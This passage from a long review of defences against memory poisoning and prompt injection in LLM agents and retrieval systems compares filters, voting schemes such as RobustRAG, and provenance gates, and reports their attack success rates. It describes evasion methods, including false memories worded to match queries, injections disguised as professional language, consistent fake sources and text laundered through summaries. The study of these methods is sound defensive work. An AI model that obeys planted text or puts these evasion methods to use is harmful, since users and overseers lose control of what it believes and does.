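| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis without its language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The full screen thus caught 83.2% of indirect injections, with a low false positive rate of 3.5%. Karunanidhi's summary pairs the 83.2% with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for the version without the language model.

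Much of the 0.832 came from detecting strings that looked like credentials, not from recognising instructions. Without its language model, Aegis flagged 155 of the 250 indirect injections. Its detector for secrets flagged all 155 because the attack texts contained such strings, while its rules for injected instructions flagged none.

The screen rejected none of the 360 false memories. It had rejected 109 of 124,462 exchanges while loading the genuine chat histories, because they seemed to contain credentials. With no other defence active, the false memories reduced accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A false memory ranked first among the retrieved memories for every question, and false memories took up three of the 15 places on average.

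Karunanidhi builds Aegis, the product being tested, and also chose the attack and the measures. Aegis did poorly, which makes a bias in its favour less likely, although a vendor can also benefit from the argument that no other filter would do better. Karunanidhi tested only Aegis on the false memories and ran the other screens on injected instructions and harmless texts, so the claim that they would also miss false memories is based on an argument rather than a test.

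### Can a text reveal that it is false?

According to that argument, a filter can't detect a false statement from its text alone. The sentence "You have 15 playlists" is the same whether the user has 15 or 20, so a filter that checks only the sentence has to treat it the same way in both cases. To detect the error, the filter would already need the correct number.

This can be stated more exactly. Let r(x) be the probability that a filter flags a text x. Then

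TPR − FPR = Σ_x r(x) · [P(x | planted) − P(x | harmless)],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and the two probabilities are the shares of planted and of harmless texts that consist of x. If statements about playlists make up 2% of both groups, flagging them all adds two percentage points to both rates and gains nothing. If notices that send people to an unfamiliar address to enter a password make up 20% of the planted texts and 0.1% of the harmless ones, flagging them adds 20 points to the true positive rate and only 0.1 to the false positive rate. A filter can therefore catch some false statements without knowing what is true, as long as attackers write different things from honest people.

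This could explain why PromptArmor caught 42.50% of MPBench's less obvious attacks while Aegis caught no false memories. Every planted text in MPBench has one of six aims: stealing credentials, extracting data, biasing recommendations, bypassing a security check, triggering an unauthorised action, or making the agent trust the wrong source. The text has to contain whatever its aim requires. For example, the false Wi-Fi policy has to name the outside address where people will enter their passwords, and a false record of a past task includes a download from the attacker's site. A language model with general information about password theft can flag such an address as suspicious without access to the company's real policy. The false playlist memory needs only a wrong number, which looks no more suspicious than the correct one.

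Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Dash and colleagues give a single detection rate for false facts, false records and extra steps together, so the rate for false facts alone could be higher or lower than 42.50%. The two experiments also used different filters. Running PromptArmor on Karunanidhi's 360 memories would help show whether the explanation is correct.

If the explanation is right, PromptArmor detected signs of an attack rather than falsity, and it might also flag a true notice from a company that uses an outside login page. Its false positive rate of 1.00% doesn't rule this out, because Dash and colleagues don't report that the harmless texts included true statements that look like attacks.

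Attackers can also remove some of the clues by wording malicious goals in the normal language of a profession. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes Pai's earlier experiments with this method. The rewording reduced the detection rate by 84 percentage points for a language model given a few example injections. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the reworded texts, but it is built to detect harmful content and had caught only 11.1% of the undisguised ones. Pai had also not kept the original reworded texts, so the Llama Guard 3 test used substitutes.

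PARSE scores each sentence for signs of injection and rewrites the suspicious ones. In tests on 122 tasks with real professional documents, such as company filings and regulations, it reduced attack success from 25.4% to 15.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of defences tested. PARSE extracts a document's factual claims before rewriting it, then checks that they are all still there. This keeps the document useful, but it would also protect a false claim from the rewriting.

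Karunanidhi's argument is weaker against filters that contain a language model, because they also have the knowledge the model gained in training. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about the Log4Shell vulnerability in Park and colleagues' tests, and a filter built on it could presumably do the same. But its training wouldn't cover how many playlists a user has or what researchers discovered last week. A filter could also compare a new memory with older ones and find that the user once mentioned 20 playlists. That would reveal a contradiction but not which number is right, because people's circumstances change. Some of LongMemEval's questions are about such changes. Karunanidhi allows for this, and claims only that telling true from false generally requires information from outside the text.

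### Telling the model what not to save

A developer can also put protection in the agent's own prompt. *Hidden in Memory* tested this against what it calls sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. One defence added instructions not to save anything based only on an outside document. Another used longer instructions of this kind that a language model had refined over many trials. The researchers also put markers around outside documents, with a reminder not to trust them, and combined these with the shorter instructions. They then repeated the tests with attacks adapted to each defence.

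The table shows how often the models stored the false memory in 500 tests about users' preferences, beliefs and similar matters.

| Model | No defence | Refined instructions | Refined instructions, adapted attack | Markers and simple instructions | Markers and simple instructions, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
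| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

Both defences protected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but the refined instructions largely failed on Kimi K2.6 once the attack was adapted to them. Markers with simple instructions worked better on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, while the refined instructions worked better on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without markers, the simple instructions hardly helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false memories. A developer can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

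Every one of these attacks included an instruction to save something, so the results don't show whether the same prompts would stop an agent from saving a plain false fact on its own initiative. The study also tested a document scanner, a language model that looks for injected instructions before the agent reads a document. With the open model Gemma 4 26B, the scanner flagged at least 99.9% of the planted texts and no harmless documents. But every planted text contained an instruction, so this result doesn't show whether the scanner would catch a plain false statement.

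The prompts might still block false facts better than a filter would, because their main rule concerns where information comes from. An agent that followed the rule would refuse to save a false playlist count from a web page, however ordinary the wording, but it would also refuse to save a landlord's genuine new account number from a letter. To check normal use, the researchers had users directly ask the agents to remember something, and the agents saved a memory in 839 of 840 cases. None of those requests involved a document, so the check does not show how many useful facts the agents would fail to save.

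## Do defences against false statements stop injected instructions?

Filters that look for injected commands miss most false statements. Defences against false statements do better against injected commands, at least in systems that only answer questions. Several of them limit how much any one document can affect the answer rather than trying to recognise lies, so they also limit the effect of a document that contains a command.

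### Ten documents, two of them hostile

Suppose a user asks the purchasing agent whether supplier A has recalled any parts, and a search returns ten web pages, two of them written by an attacker. An ordinary system gives the model all ten pages together. The attacker's pages can mislead the model with a false recall notice, or contain a command to answer "yes" regardless of what the other pages contain.

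The system could instead query the model ten times, each time with the question and a single page, and take the most common answer. Each hostile page then affects only its own run, whether it contains the false notice or the command. In both cases, two runs answer "yes" and eight answer "no", so the system answers "no".

This only works if enough honest pages address the question. If six of the eight honest pages don't mention recalls, the runs that read them should answer "I don't know", which leaves the vote tied at two to two.

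### How RobustRAG combines the answers

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a defence called RobustRAG. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", so they designed two other ways to combine them.

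One of them counts keywords. The system discards every "I don't know", extracts the keywords from each remaining answer, and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A hostile passage can add at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least

μ = min(α · n, β),

where n is the number of remaining answers. For short questions, α is 0.2 and β is 3. The model then answers the question from the kept keywords alone, without seeing any passage.

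This threshold is much lower than a majority. With ten usable answers, μ is 2, so a keyword that both hostile pages support gets through along with the honest one, and the model has to choose between them. With five usable answers or fewer, the keywords from a single hostile page get through. Higher thresholds would remove more hostile keywords, but also more honest ones.

The other method combines the runs while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the system adds them up across passages and picks the token with the highest total. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one hostile passage can't raise any token's total by more than 1. For long answers, if the leading token is only slightly ahead, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

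### What the certificate guarantees

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no attack of a given size will make the answer wrong. The proof is simplest when the system takes a vote among the answers from each passage. Suppose it retrieves k passages and the attacker inserts k′ of them, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The remaining k − k′ genuine passages produce the same answers as before. If the leading answer among them is ahead by more than k′ votes, it wins regardless of what the attacker writes. With ten passages, two of them malicious, a lead of six to two among the genuine answers is enough, but five to three is not. For free text, they work out every answer an attacker could cause and score the worst one.

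The test used ten passages, one of them hostile, and the small model Mistral 7B. The certificate covered 71% of multiple-choice questions about current events. With keyword counting, it covered 38% of short-answer questions about current events and 26% of those from Natural Questions. Without an attack, the defended system answered 71% of the current-events questions correctly, and the undefended system answered 69%. The certified share fell to zero when half of the passages were hostile.

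The proof holds whatever the hostile passages contain, so it covers both false statements and instructions. But it covers only the final answer, not anything else the model might do while reading a passage.

Xiang and colleagues also ran attacks using injected commands and PoisonedRAG-style false passages. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer, with and without keyword counting.

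| Model and task | Command, no defence | Command, RobustRAG | False passage, no defence | False passage, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, current events | 66% | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 85% | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 100% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, current events | 97% | 12% | 76% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 93% | 10% | 38% | 9% |
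| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 98% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

On Natural Questions, injected commands succeeded more than twice as often as false passages against the undefended systems. With RobustRAG, the two success rates differed by at most one percentage point. This fits the defence's design, which limits each document's influence without examining what is wrong with it. Some attacks probably still succeeded because few benign passages could answer the question.

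### Removing similar texts and asking the model itself

An attacker who plants several documents for one question often generates them all in the same way, so their vectors lie close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in a two-stage defence. The system first divides the retrieved documents into two groups with a standard clustering method and removes a group whose members are suspiciously similar. It also compares the documents' wording, to avoid discarding honest ones grouped with a single hostile one. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, discards those that seem malicious or conflict with the rest, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

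The table shows attack success rates with one hostile document per question, averaged over three question sets from the published figures.

| Defence | GPT-4o, command | GPT-4o, false passage | Llama 3.1 8B, command | Llama 3.1 8B, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 37% | 95% | 75% |
| RobustRAG, keyword counting | 25% | 26% | 10% | 32% |
| TrustRAG, cluster removal only | 38% | 35% | 60% | 48% |
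| TrustRAG, both stages | 2% | 6% | 4% | 13% |

Cluster removal made almost no difference with GPT-4o, because a single document doesn't form a cluster. Most of the protection came from comparing passages with the model's own knowledge, which worked slightly better against commands than against false passages. A passage that leads to the wrong answer conflicts with that knowledge, whether it states the answer as fact or tells the model to give it. But the model has to read the command to make the comparison, so TrustRAG has no guarantee like RobustRAG's.

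In both studies, a command counted as successful only if the system gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The tests therefore don't cover commands with other aims, such as giving the right answer and adding a link to the attacker's website.

TrustRAG also depends on the model already knowing the answer. When every retrieved document was hostile, Llama 3.1 8B with TrustRAG still answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly, so those answers must have come from its training. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested the defence on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can answer only from the documents. Even with no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. An agent usually searches for things it doesn't know, such as this month's prices or a landlord's account number, so its situation may be closer to the NeoQA test.

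How researchers score the answers can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested 100 questions from HotpotQA with one planted passage each. With or without TrustRAG, 60 of the answers contained the attacker's answer, so the defence appeared to have no effect. But many of the defended answers mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. A language model that judged whether each answer endorsed the claim counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. Simply telling the answering model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements to 61.

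### Looking for contradictions

RobustRAG's keyword counting loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that, in tests with GPT-4o-mini, keyword counting lowered the quality score of generated biographies from 81 to 61 out of 100 when there was no attack. Their own method also has the model answer from each document separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the chosen documents in full and writes the final answer.

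This defence kept the biography score at 80 without an attack and at 78 to 79 when one of the ten documents contained a command. The undefended system's score fell to 10 when the command was in the last document. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false documents.

The method assumes that a hostile document produces an answer that contradicts the answers from honest documents. This is reasonable for false statements, which have to change the answer to do any harm. But an attacker could write a document that answers the question correctly and also tells the model to do something else. The contradiction check would accept that document, and the model would then read the command in the final step. RobustRAG's keyword method is less exposed because its final step receives only keywords.

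### When the sources copy each other

A vote is most useful when the sources make their mistakes independently. If ten pages each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, six or more of them will be wrong about 0.6% of the time, but if all ten copied the same page, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. An attacker can exploit this without giving the agent a command, by publishing the same false claim on several websites or getting honest websites to repeat it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a vote over finished answers selects the attacker's answer whenever most of the voters share it.

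*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests several defences against attackers who plant up to five false documents for each question, in a system that retrieves five documents. The attacks mix three methods of writing the false documents so that they are less alike and harder to remove as a cluster. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| False documents planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
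|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 13% | 5% |

RobustRAG gave little protection even when only two of the five documents were false, possibly because of its low keyword threshold. If Wei and colleagues kept the original settings, a system with five documents would keep every keyword from every answer. A strict majority vote might have done better with two false documents, but not with three or more.

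ShieldRAG, the study's own defence, searches for more evidence on each of the separate answers, excluding the documents that suggested them. It combines what it finds with the model's own knowledge. An attacker who knew how its filter worked and could make up to ten rewrites per question raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 27% on HotpotQA. The study tested only false documents, so it doesn't show how ShieldRAG handles commands.

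A single document can also imitate agreement, as ToxicRAG's passages do with their supposed endorsements, but a vote over documents would still count it once. Lu and colleagues didn't test their attack against RobustRAG. However, combining separate answers doesn't reliably stop even one well-written false document. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested another single-document attack against a defence of RobustRAG's type, and it succeeded 43% of the time on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO.

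Most of these defence tests used small models, and the strongest model in Zhou's and Wei's experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models still need some protection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks through poisoned context succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.3 and 93% on Llama 4.

### Declining to answer

A system can also refuse to answer when its sources look suspicious. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system abstain if the passages' retrieval scores look unusual. With one planted passage per question, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim, but with five it stopped none. This is probably because a planted passage stands out among four genuine ones but not when all five are planted.

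Abstaining when separate answers disagree could help against both false statements and injected instructions, since either can cause the disagreement. But it also lets an attacker block an answer just by planting a contradiction.

Agents can ask for help instead of stopping. Park and colleagues planted false write-ups for agents that look for security holes. They recommend that an agent treat a plan as provisional if the plan depends mainly on one claim the agent can't check, and then look for more evidence or ask a person. These extra steps would slow the agent down most on newly discovered vulnerabilities, where it depends most on outside information.

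### Why a vote protects answers better than actions

Ji and colleagues distinguish injection against question-answering systems from injection against agents, which is meant to take over the agents' tool calls. None of the tests of RobustRAG and TrustRAG described above gave the model tools.

A vote among separate runs can't undo actions those runs have already taken with tools. Suppose each of the ten runs can send email and obeys a hostile page's command 5% of the time. If two runs read hostile pages, the chance that at least one sends the attacker's email is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, and the email stays sent even if the other eight runs outvote the hostile answer. A developer can avoid this by giving the separate runs no tools and letting only the combined answer determine what the agent does. An obeyed command can then add at most one wrong vote, just as a false statement would.

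A vote needs several sources, and many actions depend on only one. For example, the account number for the December bill appears only in the bill. If an attacker has changed it, running the model ten times on the same file will usually produce the same wrong number each time. The same is true of a meeting time in an email or a command in the only web page the user asked the agent to summarise. Looking for further sources helps only if a correct one exists, as with Park and colleagues' false write-ups. They warn that an attacker could also publish several consistent write-ups to defeat such a comparison, though they didn't test this.

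Agents also combine facts from different places. To choose a supplier, an agent might take the price from one page, the delivery time from another and the spending limit from a company document, so no single page supports the whole decision. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, without any attack, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. It answered 81% correctly without RobustRAG and 43% with it. An agent that lost this much accuracy would often take the wrong action even without an attack.

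Voting on the agent's outputs can also fail when honest runs express the same decision in different words. *SMSR* (2026) examined agents with long-term memory in which an attacker had planted one false entry. When the system counted identical wordings, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 cases, because the runs that used the planted entry all made the same specific claim, while the honest runs split their votes by saying "I don't know" in many different ways. When the system counted the same outputs by verdict, the attack succeeded in 2 of 15 cases. That low rate was partly luck, since the attack succeeded in 38% of 450 cases when the researchers repeated the experiment.

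## Can tracking where text came from protect both beliefs and goals?

Provenance is a record of where a text came from and through which channel. It can be useful even when a vote among sources can't help because only one document has the answer, such as the account number on a bill. If the record shows that an account number came from an email and not from the user, the system can handle the number with more caution, however convincing the email is.

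A system can use this record to give text from untrusted channels less weight when it selects what the model reads, which is meant to protect the agent's beliefs. Alternatively, it can use the record to limit which actions the text can authorise while still letting the model read it, which is meant to protect the user's goals and rules. In the supplier example, the first kind of system might rank a stranger's recall notice below the company's own records. The second kind would let the agent read the notice but not pay a new supplier on the notice's authority.

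### Ranking memories by trust

Aegis, the memory system whose screen let through all 360 of Karunanidhi's false memories, has another defence that works when the agent retrieves memories. It labels each memory with the trust level of the channel it arrived through, and ranks memories by a weighted sum. Leaving out terms for other properties, such as a memory's age, the score of a memory m for a question q is

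score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m),

where sim is the similarity between the question and the memory, τ (tau) is the trust value, and w_s and w_t are the weights of the two. The trust value is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations.

A false memory can make up for its lower trust by resembling the question more closely. The genuine memory stays ahead only while

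Δsim < w_t · Δτ / w_s,

where Δsim is the false memory's advantage in similarity and Δτ is the gap in trust, here 0.7. With the default weights, the limit is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the default setting should have made little difference. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight and lowered the similarity weight, which moved the limit to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544.

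The table shows the share of 120 questions that the agent answered correctly. Without any attack, it answered 85.0% correctly.

| Which memories came through untrusted channels | Trust ignored | Default weights | Raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The false ones and a fifth of the irrelevant genuine ones | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The true evidence, with no false memories present | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

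As the formula predicts, the default weights had almost no effect, and the raised weight recovered part of the loss. But in the first test, only the false memories were labeled untrusted, so the label alone identified them. In the second test, about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless, and the raised weight still helped. Some of that gain came from removing distractions, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained evidence for the answers.

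In the third test, the raised weight reduced correct answers from 103 to 5. No relevant memories reached the model for any question. The model mostly said it didn't know, so the user would at least have noticed the problem.

This collapse occurred because the raised weight lets a loosely related trusted memory outrank an untrusted one that matches the question perfectly. A trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.5 scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.47, while the perfectly matching untrusted memory scores 0.45. Each question's history of about 250 exchanges apparently included enough loosely related trusted ones to fill all 15 places.

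False memories still got through more easily than genuine evidence. In the first test, they took up 8.8% of the places, or about 1.3 of 15, even with the raised weight. This was probably because their author had phrased them to match the questions, which nobody had done for the genuine evidence.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable, because any weight large enough to stop the attacker will also shut out untrusted text entirely. But the experiments tested only two settings. Overcoming the attacker's advantage of 0.32 takes a trust weight about 0.46 times the similarity weight, and the raised setting used 0.78 times, so a milder setting might have kept more of the evidence. It would also have left less margin against a better attack, and an attacker who refined the wording of the false memories could probably gain an advantage of more than 0.32.

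### Would a cap on untrusted text work better?

As an alternative, Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that come from untrusted channels. This would stop trusted memories from displacing all the untrusted ones, while keeping untrusted ones from dominating the context. Nobody has built or tested this for Aegis, but the published figures give some idea of how it would perform.

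Without a defence, the false memories took up three of the 15 places, so capping untrusted memories at three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have left one false memory among 14 trusted ones, which should help when the trusted ones contain the answer. If the true evidence is also untrusted, the one place would probably go to a false memory instead, because a false memory ranked first for every question when the system ignored trust. A cap would therefore fix the worst failure in the third test, but only if no attacker was using the same channel.

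*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a related idea, limiting how far untrusted text can move a belief rather than how many places it gets. Each report's reliability is the lower of its channel's score and its content's score, so persuasive wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. False reports from a channel with a limit of 0.2 never overturned a belief established by four trusted reports, however many the attacker sent. A true correction from that channel would presumably have failed too. The test assumed that every channel already had the right limit.

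A developer could also show the labels to the model and let it decide how much to believe, but this works unevenly. *LaunderBench* (2026) gave models the trail of citations behind a claim. When asked, many could work out that the support was weak, but this didn't reliably make their ordinary answers more cautious. All of them followed that conclusion once the prompt stated it. Repeating a claim can also reverse a model's preference for credible sources, according to a study of 13 open-weight models cited in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026).

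### Fixing authority at the moment of writing

The second use of provenance restricts what the agent does, but not what it reads or believes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives a detailed version. It starts from three ways an attacker's text can come to look trustworthy: the agent may rewrite it as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm each other. A defence that relies on a memory's wording, or on a reconstructed history of what the memory was based on, can fail because these steps change that evidence.

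In Louck's design, a program outside the model records the origin of every memory when the agent writes it, based only on the channel the memory came through. Memories from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions. The agent's own notes may only inform it, and outside text may not authorise anything. A summary or tool output inherits the least trusted origin among its inputs, so rewriting a web page can't give it more authority.

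Before a payment, a change of settings or another consequential action, a gate checks whether the value that matters, such as the payee, came from untrusted memory. If it did, the action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. The approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works once, so an attacker can't change the payee after the user has agreed.

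Suppose an email tells the banking agent that a biller has changed its account number, and the agent saves the new number. When the user later asks the agent to pay the bill, the gate blocks a payment to the new account unless, for example, the company's register and the bank both confirm the number, or the user approves the payment. The gate applies the same rule whether the email gave an order or stated the new number as a fact.

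### What the proof covers

Louck checked the design with a formal model of an agent that has three memory slots and at most two sessions. A program went through all 3,270 states the model can reach and found none in which untrusted text authorised a consequential action without confirmation from two trusted parties or the user's approval. When the gate relied on wording or on a reconstructed history instead, the program found a violation in which the agent stored untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it. It also found violations when the system didn't record origins as it wrote text to memory.

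Real agents have far more than three memories. Louck therefore also had the program check that no single step can break the security property, and argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. A complete machine-checked proof covering agents of every size doesn't exist yet.

The theorem also guarantees less than the phrase "secure memory" suggests. The gate's condition for allowing an action is the security property itself, so safety follows by construction, as Louck acknowledges. The proof adds that no sequence of rewriting and storing can bypass the condition, provided that every origin label is correct. *Conflux* (2026) describes another system with this kind of conditional guarantee and calls accurate provenance its "most contestable" assumption. The gate must also identify which memory supplied the payee, which is difficult if the model pieced the value together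 from several texts.

### How well it worked, and what it cost

Louck tested the design on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of GPT-5. The rival defences were Louck's own simplified versions of published ideas. The last column covers legitimate actions that only an untrusted source supported.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions done without asking |
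|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Reconstructing the history | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Authority fixed to origin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Louck reports full utility because the gate allowed every legitimate action that two trusted parties had confirmed. The last column shows the drawback, which is that an agent with this gate has to ask its user about every legitimate action whose key value comes only from outside text, even if one trusted party has confirmed it. It is unknown how often two independent confirmations exist in practice, and for a bill from a small local business there may be none.

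*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), which measures the drawbacks of approval gates on six models, cites an argument that repeated approval requests make people check each one less carefully and so weaken the defence. It also cites evidence that planted warnings can make agents hold back legitimate actions, so an attacker may be able to exploit an agent's caution.

The rule about two parties depends on the parties being independent. When Louck let the attacker control one trusted party, no attack succeeded, but when the attacker controlled two independent ones, 67% did. Attacks through two parties that shared a data source also succeeded 67% of the time against a gate that only counted parties, but a gate that checked for shared sources stopped them all. That check needs an honest and complete record of sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that separate recorded origins can't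 rule out a common source that nobody recorded, and that parties who want to look independent may hide one. If two registers had both copied the false recall notice without noting where they got it, the gate would count them as two confirmations.

### A firewall that matches authority to risk

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues, who named the laundering problem, proposed a memory firewall that requires stronger support for more consequential actions. An agent may read or search based on outside text, but opening a saved workflow requires support from the user's own history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a recorded confirmation from the user. Each claim in a memory has only as much authority as its least trusted source. If the firewall can't identify which memory supports an action, it uses the trust level of the least trusted candidate.

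With correct labels, the firewall let through no unauthorised high-risk actions in any of the tests, which included 629 attacks based on recorded AgentDojo runs and 1,824 malicious web pages. A keyword filter for injected prompts let through 61% of the attacks from web pages. Nearly all the legitimate high-risk actions succeeded too, but the team had recorded a confirmation for each of them and for none of the attacks, so the firewall only had to read that record correctly.

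The tests with faulty records are more informative:

| Fault | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of origin labels missing | 0% | 81% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 9% | 100% |
| 10% of actions labelled as less risky than they are | 11% | 100% |

False labels let attacks through, while missing labels cause some of the user's legitimate actions to fail. When the system had to find the confirming memory among 20 distractors, 21% of legitimate actions also failed because that memory wasn't among the ten it retrieved.

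Xu and colleagues also asked the memory writer to mention sources in the text, without a gate to enforce anything. In one set of synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 97% of the time with these notes and 87% without them. The source has to be in a field that the model can't write to, and something other than the model has to act on it.

### Keeping the user's own words through a summary

A summary of a long conversation can make an attacker's account number look like something the user requested. To prevent this, Fei and colleagues let the agent work from the summary but give the system that sets its permissions only the user's messages, copied word for word.

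When a message arrives, it gets a cryptographic tag that nobody can forge without the key. After a compaction, a gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If one is missing, the agent can't make any tool calls until the problem is fixed. An attacker who tampers with the record can stop the agent from working, but can't shape its permissions. The gate checks order and count because an attacker might otherwise replay an old request or leave out the message in which the user cancelled it. None of eight attacks designed against the finished gate got any of the attacker's text into the permissions.

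The team then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions:

| Source of the permissions | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest message only | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All the user's verified messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| All the user's verified messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
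| All the user's verified messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, without compaction | The whole conversation | 2 | 27 |

The checks take less than half a millisecond per request. Most of the lost tasks seem to come from working with a summary, since the agent did almost as well when it read only the user's messages as when it read the full conversation.

In these sessions, presenting the summary as a tool result worked nearly as well as the gate. The difference appeared in the test with the false rent notice. The user's latest message in that test named no account, so permissions based on that message alone allowed a payment to anyone. When permissions were based on all the user's messages, including the one that gave the landlord's account number, the gate blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

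Dabirsiaghi tested a simpler repair for coding agents that mistake a forged user label for a real one. After each compaction, ordinary code compares everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed. If a claim resembles outside text more than it resembles any of the user's messages, the code marks its author as unknown. This caught 77% of the claims falsely attributed to the user and wrongly marked 2% of the legitimate ones. Requiring an exact quotation caught nearly all the false claims, but also marked at least 72% of the legitimate ones, because good summaries paraphrase. A warning in the summariser's prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the false claims. Harnesses that keep each speaker's role in a separate field don't need this repair.

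### Why knowing the source doesn't settle the truth

All these designs establish who supplied a text. Fei and colleagues prove how little this helps when the user leaves a value to a document and the system can't verify the document's source. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate document, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

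p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text that the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a system accepts 95% of genuine rent notices and the distance is 0.1, it must also accept at least 85% of the forged ones. Verifying the user's messages doesn't change this, because those messages are the same whoever wrote the notice.

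If the landlord signs every notice, an agent can easily reject a forgery that lacks the signature. But a signature shows only who sent a notice, and the sender can still be wrong or lying. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines its terms so that a claim can be stored, authenticated and supported by the rules for evidence without being true, and can also be true without being supported.

Provenance can still be evidence about truth on average. Suppose 1% of the account changes a company receives through its supplier portal are fraudulent, compared with 30% of those it receives by email. A careful agent would then check the emailed changes first. But 70% of them are genuine, and the label can't show which ones. The third ranking test shows what happens when a system treats such a label as conclusive.

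*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared grading whether each claim was false with tracing whether it came from a known falsehood. The two methods agreed on every claim by a Qwen model. With a Llama model, tracing missed 1,524 false claims and flagged 120 that asserted nothing false. A model can repeat a falsehood without naming its source, or cite a falsehood without endorsing it. The tracing relied partly on what the models cited, so source labels kept by the system itself might have missed fewer false claims.

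### When a permitted action depends on an untrusted fact

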